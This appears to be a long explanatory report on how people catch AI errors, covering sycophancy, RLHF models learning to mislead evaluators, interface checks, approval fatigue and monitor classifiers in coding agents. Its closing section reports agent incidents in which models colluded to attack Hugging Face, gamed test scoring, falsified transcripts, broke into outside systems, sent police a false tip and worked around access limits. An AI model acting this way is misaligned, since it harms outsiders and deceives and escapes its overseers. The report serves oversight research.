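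Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's correction to the model reached all of them within five days of the first release. Judging by the warning labels, a message to everyone would probably have changed few decisions.

Users had helped cause the problem. The update included a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it had liked it.

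Users also helped to expose the problem, since the developer withdrew the April update after what VentureBeat (2025) calls widespread reports of excessive flattery. These reports are consistent with the finding that most of Bo's students noticed nothing, because the update praised almost any idea and, with hundreds of millions of users, a small share who notice is enough to alert the developer. Teaching people to recognise and report flattery might therefore be worthwhile even if it does little to protect each of them.

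The withdrawal did not solve the wider problem. OpenAI returned to a less sycophantic version, but nobody had shown that it was free of sycophancy. When Cheng and colleagues published their test of 11 models almost a year later, GPT-4o and its competitors still often sided with people who were in the wrong. A rollback fixes a fault only if the earlier version lacks it, and this kind of flattery was common across the industry. The rollback also could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

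More lasting remedies require changes in the model's training, and some of these work poorly. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on prompts that openly ask for a bad behaviour, so that it will not show the behaviour when nobody asks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this with false claims about arithmetic and found that it rarely led the model to reject the claim and give the right answer, which is what a user with a misconception needs. However, *Check My Work?* (2025), which measured how far a student's suggested answer changes a model's own, found that more capable models were less prone to follow the student.

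Developers also have a commercial reason to keep some flattery. Participants in Cheng's experiments rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, so a company that removes sycophancy may lose users' approval.

### Phishing training at a US hospital system

Evidence about chatbot lessons comes mostly from short experiments with paid volunteers, but phishing training has had a much larger test among people doing their normal jobs. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees failed if they clicked on the link.

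The trial had five groups of nearly 4,000 people each. In the control group, clicking a phishing link led to an error page. In the other four, it led to a training page on how to recognise phishing. Two of these groups got a page to read, and two got an interactive exercise with questions. Within each pair, one group got a general lesson and the other got a lesson about the email that the person had just fallen for.

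On average, the training groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The effect was statistically reliable but much smaller than the differences in failure rate between emails.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
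| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The trained groups were about two-thirds less likely than the control group to click on the login email, which few people believed, but almost as likely to click on the one about vacation policy, which fooled the most people. An employer who tested staff only with the login email would think the training was a great success, even though an attacker could send the vacation email instead.

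During the eight months, 56% of all the employees clicked on at least one link. Many who had resisted seven emails fell for the eighth. This matters to a hospital because an attacker may need only one password to get in.

### Why the training did so little

The 1.7 points measure the effect of the whole programme, and a lesson might have a larger effect on someone who takes it. Employees saw a lesson only after clicking, which about 10% of them did in a typical month. More than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. A hospital still has to judge a programme by what its staff do, including how many of them skip the lessons.

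Interactive lessons may work better. Among employees assigned to them, those who completed at least one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who completed none. Employees who completed the reading pages showed no such advantage. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lessons taught something, because if the difference arose only from careful people completing more lessons, those who completed the reading pages should have done better too.

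That argument is weaker than it looks because the interactive exercises may have selected more careful people than the reading pages did. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that selection could explain the whole difference. Employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, and they completed only 16 to 24% of these lessons, compared with 24 to 33% of the reading pages. To rule out selection, an employer would have to assign the exercise to randomly chosen employees and make sure they finished it.

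Compulsory training does not guarantee that people will pay attention. All employees also had to complete a yearly online security course with quizzes, much of it about phishing. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had finished it more than a year earlier. Either the course did not help or its benefit disappeared within weeks.

Other field studies are similarly discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-term study at another large organisation, found that training people after they clicked did not work and could have negative side effects. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that delaying the lesson until people are less busy works as well as giving it immediately, and that rewards do not help. Ho and colleagues add that trained employees in that study did no better than colleagues who only received emails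 warning them of the consequences of failing again. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder that phishing exists.

Earlier laboratory studies had found larger benefits, but their volunteers had set aside time to learn, 15 minutes in one case. AI courses are likely to face the same difficulty. The participants in Milan watched their videos because the researchers paid them to take part. If a company sends its employees the same videos, most may close the page.

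### How far phishing resembles a misaligned model

Phishing emails and sycophantic answers both become convincing through selection. Fraudsters keep using the messages that people click on, and training a model on user ratings reinforces the kinds of answers that people like. The phishing trial is also the best available evidence of how little attention busy people pay to training that interrupts their work.

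In other respects phishing should be easier to resist. An employee loses little by ignoring a suspicious email, and can check the sender's address or call the department that supposedly sent it. A chatbot user has asked for the answer and wants to use it, and most answers are useful. The chatbot also adapts to what each person writes, whereas the hospital sent the same vacation email to thousands. If training does little against phishing, it probably won't do much more against a model that has become good at producing answers people accept.

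The comparison has limits. Unlike a fraudster, a sycophantic model may deceive without anything like an intention to. Its flattering answers also usually harm only the user and the people around them, whereas one click on a phishing email can expose a whole hospital. Most importantly, no employer can make fraudsters stop, so companies have to reduce the effect of their messages. Ho and colleagues recommend technical measures such as password managers, which protect even an employee who has believed the email because they enter a password only on the genuine website. The developer of a sycophantic model can also change the model itself, which is the source of the errors.

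### Training on approval can make errors more convincing

Developers can also unintentionally make a model's errors harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Raters cannot always tell whether an answer is right, so the model may learn to give answers that only look right.

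Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training methods. They trained two versions of a model that answered questions about long texts, each with a different reward model that had learned from human judgements. They also trained a model that wrote programs, rewarding it for passing two simple tests because their evaluators usually checked code with a few simple tests of their own.

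The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after this training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. Correct judgements earned them more money. The table gives the pass-through rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct.

| Task | Before training | After training |
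|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers had hardly become more accurate, so *e* stayed about the same, but *p* rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Carelessness does not explain the rise, because the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

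Before training, the question-answering model sometimes contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when defending a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The wrong programs became harder to read, contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that the students looked for first, and often passed every test the students wrote. A course based on the earlier outputs would have taught people to look for signs that the later outputs no longer showed.

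These models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators worked under time limits, so the effect may differ in size for current products. Later evidence suggests that the problem also affects deployed systems. Ratings from ordinary users helped produce the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and participants in Cheng's 2026 experiments gave higher ratings to the replies that distorted their judgement.

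Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often. A developer who can check answers reliably can therefore lower both *e* and *p* by changing the reward. This is feasible for programs and exam questions, but much harder for advice about a quarrel, which may have no agreed answer to reward.

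## Changing the interface: explanations, confidence and forced checks

Training only helps users who took it and remember it when an AI system makes a mistake. An interface can give every user a reason to doubt the AI's answer at each decision, or withhold the answer until the user has thought about the problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite medical research in which interventions of this kind improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

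Interface changes can also backfire. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions made people's reliance on AI more appropriate in seven, less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six. This count ignores effect sizes, but it is a good reason to test each design before trusting it.

### Why explanations can increase overreliance

An explanation should help users catch an AI's mistakes, just as written working helps a maths teacher find the faulty step and reject the answer. But checking the steps takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues argue that most people instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. Any explanation, whatever its content, then makes the system look more competent.

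*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the Columbia study that found wrong explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by 21 points. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether moles were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from a model that was right about ten of them. The help took one of four forms, and the table gives the change in accuracy for each in percentage points.

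| Help | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the image areas that mattered most | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Over all 12 images, they still raised accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction and confidence alone. If the gains and losses stayed the same, explanations would give higher average accuracy until the model was wrong about 42% of the time, so a developer who looked only at that average would choose them. But the average counts all errors equally, even though missing a melanoma is the worst error and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

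The explanations were persuasive partly because the language model wrote them to fit a prediction that another model had already made. When that prediction was wrong, the language model seldom invented features and more often cited genuine criteria, such as an irregular border, that the mole met only partly or unclearly. Someone who has just read that a border is irregular may well see it that way. The explanations therefore gave users an argument for the prediction but little independent evidence that it was right. Xu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have made it sound more confident, so other explanations could do less harm.

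The study also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a picture. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, but without help they named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. They had little accuracy to lose, so this is weaker evidence that they resisted the AI's errors than it seems. A comparison with medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more, is more informative. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that the doctors did best with a prediction and no explanation. They improved by 8.1 points more than with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

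In another experiment, explanations increased overreliance without making people more accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of talent. They judged 20 examples with each interface, and the AI was wrong about four of them. The table shows how often people misjudged those four and how long they took per example on average.

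| Interface | Tutors' errors | Lay errors | Tutors' time | Lay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 6.7 s | 7.2 s |
| AI verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% | 5.9 s | 6.9 s |
| AI verdict and written explanation | 75.0% | 79.7% | 10.3 s | 11.9 s |

People got more than half of these examples wrong without any AI, so the AI did not cause all the errors in the lower rows. Adding a written explanation to the verdict still increased overreliance. It also made people take about 75% longer, which was slower than working without AI. Highlighting the relevant words instead did not reliably increase overreliance, but it took about as much time as the explanation and did not improve accuracy either.

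The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the lay participants did, but they also rejected more of its correct ones and were less accurate overall (71.2% compared with 74.7%). Without AI, the tutors had done no better than the lay participants. Their training may have made them more willing to disagree with the AI without making them better at recognizing when it was wrong.

### Confidence displays depend on the model

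A confidence display is meant to help users choose which answers to check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 30. If the wrong answers all have the lowest confidence scores, the user can catch all 20. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the user will catch about six by checking the 30 lowest, the same as by checking 30 at random. The pass-through rate *p* is then 70% instead of zero, even though the display looks the same and the user follows it just as carefully.

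Confidence scores help users decide what to check only if they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is calibrated on average, but its scores don't help the user choose which answers to check.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how well one model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They gave GPT-5-mini questions that ranged from science and long documents to spotting deception, and had it answer each one 20 times and state its confidence. They then adjusted the confidence scores using questions with known answers, which an ordinary user could not do. Even so, the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the three sets of deception tasks it separated them no better than chance.

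The confidence scores had some value on the other tasks. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the main test questions correctly, but only 37.7% of a subset with especially low confidence. People recruited online answered 28.4% of that subset correctly. Displaying the scores could have warned them that the model was probably wrong, but most of them would not have known the right answer.

The researchers tried to help people with these difficult questions by showing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This could encourage people to compare the answers instead of accepting one. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own accuracy. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's main answer was right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong.

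Most of the benefit therefore came from people adopting correct answers. The smaller improvement may also be real. If so, it would account for about a third of the total benefit, because the model was wrong on most of these questions. But participants tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Another design relied on the model even more. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average, and people answered the parts it was least confident about. This helped with some questions about long texts, but not with deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about the deception, so the participants could not catch it.

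People can use good information about reliability, and ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy helped the AI-trained physicians. But making such ratings accurate requires access to the model's training or to many questions with known answers. A confidence display is therefore a user-side intervention that works only if someone has done this model-side work first. It is also a poor defence against misaligned behaviour if the model supplies the score itself, because a model that misleads users in its answers could also mislead them about its confidence.

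### Telling users about the system's limits

A statement of limits tells users how often a system fails, or in what circumstances, without scoring each answer, and leaves them to decide when to check. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that "20% wrong" worked better than "80% correct", but the paper's two later experiments, which used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, are less encouraging. As before, people sorted samples of dark and light cells, and the AI was always wrong about one type of sample.

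In the second experiment, people who read the warning misclassified about 17% of those samples while the AI was advising them, and people who did not read it misclassified about 30%. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and found almost no difference (32% and 35%). A group that worked without AI misclassified only 4%, so nearly everyone could have sorted the samples correctly by looking at them. Knowing how often a system fails does not tell users which answer is wrong. For example, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people given no information in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate more accurately than those who had read about it, yet followed its wrong advice most.

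A warning can make people check more without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters and chose the five best of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants but made three mistakes for each job. For example, it overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' details.

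One group read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed ratings, compared with 8.3 in the control group. They did not choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly. On average, they picked 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Reminding a third group that they were legally responsible for the decision changed neither their checking nor their choices.

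The task was easy, with every group choosing more than four of the five best applicants on average, so the warning could not have helped much. People who checked more chose better applicants, but this may be because more careful people do both. The warned group's higher opinion of their decisions is more worrying, because an employer who asked them whether the warning had worked would probably have been told that it had.

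More specific information about a model's limits does not seem to help much either. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of introducing a skin cancer model to 418 people in the UK. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the model's prediction. This information had a small effect on how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the model's real performance, and only by some measures. It had no reliable effect on their overall trust once the researchers accounted for earlier differences between people.

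The match also did not improve as people worked through 15 cases. They never learned which predictions had been wrong, so they had much less to learn from than the Berlin students did after a failure. Ventura and colleagues also measured only ratings, which cannot show whether anyone would have rejected a wrong prediction.

### Asking for the user's answer first

People who see an AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. If they have to commit to their own answer beforehand, they can see any disagreement, which gives them a reason to look again. Buçinca and colleagues tested this online with 199 people, who saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested four replacements and explained each suggestion.

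Some participants saw this advice immediately, with or without a note when the AI was uncertain. The others had to choose their own replacement first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three groups relied less on wrong advice than those who saw it immediately, but they still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

Xu, Hu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's answer first. They counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. More people were deferential when they saw the AI's answer first, and Columbia DBMI stresses that this was true even of physicians. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in those who got written explanations. However, the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and help, so each group had about 19 physicians and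 the increase amounts to about four people.

Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The AI was right in roughly four-fifths of cases, so extra deference may have helped about as much as it hurt. Answering first would matter more with a less reliable model, or where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

Answering first works best for people who already know something relevant to the question. A doctor can write down a provisional diagnosis, but someone asking about an unfamiliar law may only be able to guess. To stop a chatbot from repeating the user's mistakes, an interface could store the user's answer without passing it to the model, then show both answers side by side.

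### What forced checks cost

Answering first is one kind of forced check, a step that users must complete before they get the AI's output. An agent's request for approval is another. The word "Verify" on the NASA students' screens did not reduce errors, but the students could ignore it. A forced check guarantees that the user does something, but this may not involve much thought, since some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still missed what it showed.

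People can easily underestimate how much time forced checks take. A 30-second wait before each answer would add up to 20 minutes a day for somewho consults an AI system 40 times. Requiring users to answer first can take much longer, because they have to do the work that the AI was meant to save. An employer could limit the checks to decisions where an error would be serious, but using the model's confidence to choose those decisions would again raise the problem of whether that confidence is accurate.

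Users also tend to dislike the checks that help them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the designs helped people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. In the skin cancer study, the most deferential laypeople were less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The people who most need these checks may therefore not benefit most from them.

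A well-chosen question can burden users less. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. The AI first produced a plan. Before judging the draft, some users had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

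The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining it with the question about changing a step brought no clear advantage and may have made it less effective, so more checks are not necessarily safer. Users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, even though it reduced overreliance less.

A hospital can keep an unpopular check if its own tests show that the check prevents errors. The developer of a public chatbot has less freedom to do this, because users can switch to a competitor that answers immediately.

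## Supervising AI agents: approvals, long tasks and actions no user sees

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it, so an interface can make the user stop and think first. An agent acts by itself, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has read about them. Its user sets a goal, decides what the agent may access or change, sometimes approves single actions, and looks at a result after dozens or hundreds of steps. A trained user could prevent harm at each of these points, but several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no user.

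### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent runs on the developer's computer, which has access to the live customer database. It proposes a plan, edits the payment code, runs tests and deletes the payments it classified as duplicates. Then it reports that it has solved the problem.

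| Point in the task | What a trained developer could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and permissions | Give the agent a copy of the database | The agent has other access that the developer forgot about |
| Approving the plan | Strike out the step that deletes payments | The agent does something that was not in the plan |
| Approving single commands | Refuse the command that deletes payments | The command appears among fifty routine ones |
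| Watching the run | Interrupt when the agent edits a test instead of the payment code | The developer is doing something else |
| Reviewing the result | Read the changes and make a test purchase | The fault affects a case that nobody tries |
| Undoing the damage | Restore the old code and a backup of the database | The agent has already emailed customers |

Limiting access is the strongest of these measures, because an agent that has only a copy of the database cannot delete a real payment, even if the developer misses everything it does afterwards. Limiting access requires the developer to know what the computer is connected to, which a course on how AI models fail would not teach.

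Coding agents have relied heavily on users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, each for a line of code whose effect depends on earlier ones, and every refusal delays the work.

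### How often users approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If five requests in a thousand are dangerous, a user who judges every request correctly will approve 99.5% of all requests. To judge how well users review requests, researchers need to know what share of the dangerous ones users refuse, which the overall approval rate does not show.

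Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, and it describes something they have an opinion about. Users may often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the figure is better evidence that they read plans than that they find the dangers in them. It still suggests that plans are a good place for a check such as Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions.

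Many users also turn off some or all of the approval requests. In June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Teaching people to read requests carefully would not help when no request appears, although a course could teach them to write narrower rules.

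As users gain experience, they give agents more freedom. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to The Decoder, that share rises above 40% by roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

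### A test with planted dangerous commands

Anthropic has also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

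Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, and the other 86.4% approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue could explain this decline, although people who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue cannot explain why about five out of six testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have bothered to read requests in a project that was not theirs.

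Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only six. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed probably looked harmless to people too. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%.

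Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify changing it. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. The article also does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused.

Data from real use suggest the same, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their projects were.

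The experiment did not compare trained and untrained testers. Practice with planted commands might help a lot, as practice with false diagnoses helped the Berlin students. But a developer has to stay alert through much longer runs of harmless requests.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so most users on those plans will no longer approve each action unless they change the setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of its capability. A course on reading permission requests would lose most of its use after such a change, even if it had worked well before.

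### Fatigue or justified trust?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines "approval fatigue" as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool. On this view, the requests wear people down until they approve almost everything, so switching the requests off changes little in practice.

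The figures on experience can also be read more favourably. Someone who has used an agent for hundreds of sessions may know which tasks it does reliably, let it work on those, and save their attention for when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the rise in interruptions this way. Kai, an engineer Anthropic interviewed for *Running auto mode in production*, runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks them when necessary, but he approves each action himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him.

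But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for this reading. Users who approve every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, while those who have switched approvals off have to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat as people switched approvals off, even if they had not become better at noticing problems. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that part of the shift may be people adjusting the product to their preferences, because the default at the time required approval of each action. People who reach 750 sessions are also probably those for whom the agent had worked well.

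Each reading may be right about a different kind of decision. The planted commands are fairly strong evidence that people review single requests badly, while the rejected plans suggest that people still pay attention when the agent asks about something larger. To find out whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments, researchers would have to count the harmful actions those users stop and the ones they miss. An employer could do this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests in its developers' ordinary work, as in the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues proposed for AI advice.

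### Tasks too long to watch

Approving each step also becomes less practical as agents take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

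Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days. The figure measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs, so an agent may deliver several days' worth of work after a much shorter run. The user then has to review the work faster than a person could have produced it, or lose the time the agent saved. The agent also fails at half of the tasks of this length, so the user cannot assume the result is good.

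If the agent takes 500 actions and the user spends 15 seconds on each, approving them takes just over two hours. That might be acceptable for three days' work, but the user could still miss harm that isn't visible in any single action. In the online shop, the developer might approve a command that copies customer records into a temporary folder and, 200 requests later, another that publishes the folder. Each command looks reasonable by itself, so the developer has to remember the first when the second appears to catch the problem.

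The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that errors in the estimated human times could make METR's task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in the same analysis. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that estimates based on METR's results, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is right, many users are still supervising tasks that they could follow step by step if they were willing to.

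Developers are already moving from watching an agent's steps to checking the outcome. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes verification based on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. This saves a great deal of time, and users can learn which evidence to ask for, but the evidence comes from the agent they are checking. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people more often accepted wrong programs from a model that had learned to pass simple tests. The developer at the online shop would do better to write a test before the agent starts and keep it where the agent cannot change it.

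### Incidents with no user to train

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 took part in the attack.

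The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead. The agents joined the attack even though they had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A clearer task description might therefore not have stopped them, so teaching users to write better prompts would have been an unreliable remedy.

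No customer had requested any of this or could have refused it. Only OpenAI's staff could have supervised the agents, and they would have had to read about ten messages a minute, day and night. Even afterwards, Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained small passages that the agents under study had falsified, so even a diligent supervisor reading those transcripts would have seen different commands from the ones the agents ran.

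In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or got around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

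In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a site about unsolved murders and filled in its form as if it were a person who might have information. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.

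The police department's own filter therefore limited the harm before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. Other outsiders were less well protected. In July Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three did not notice. A developer who uses an agent can weigh the risk to their own files against the time saved, but these organisations had no such choice. Training Claude's users would not have protected them, because when no user sees an action, the pass-through rate *p* is 100%, however good the training is.

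People were partly at fault in those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. But the company also found fault with the models, which tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and which were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

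Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. People can still examine the few cases such a search finds, but they depend on a model to find them.

All of these incidents happened at AI companies or their testing partners, and the models in the cybersecurity tests ran without some of the safeguards that customers get, so an ordinary user is much less likely to set off something on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. But the underlying behaviour also occurs outside tests. Anthropic calls most of the cases in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In an everyday example from the company's article on auto mode, Claude tried to publish a report on a public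 code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier blocked it.

### What trained operators can do

An operator, whoever sets up an agent and decides what it can access, can prevent some of this harm without having to notice a bad action as it happens. The main options are to limit the agent's access, keep its actions reversible and make sure someone or something can stop the run.

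Limits on access work even if the agent behaves badly and nobody is watching. An agent without internet access cannot submit a form to the police. In another case from inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. A classifier caught the attempt, but it would not have been needed if the operator had not given the agent the power to assign such roles. Strict limits take work to maintain, however. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but notes that someone has to configure each new capability. An agent that cannot reach the internet is also less useful.

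Expert operators can still choose the wrong limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity exercise, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. These operators probably knew more about how models fail than almost any customer does. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard, and Anthropic has switched it off for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring works.

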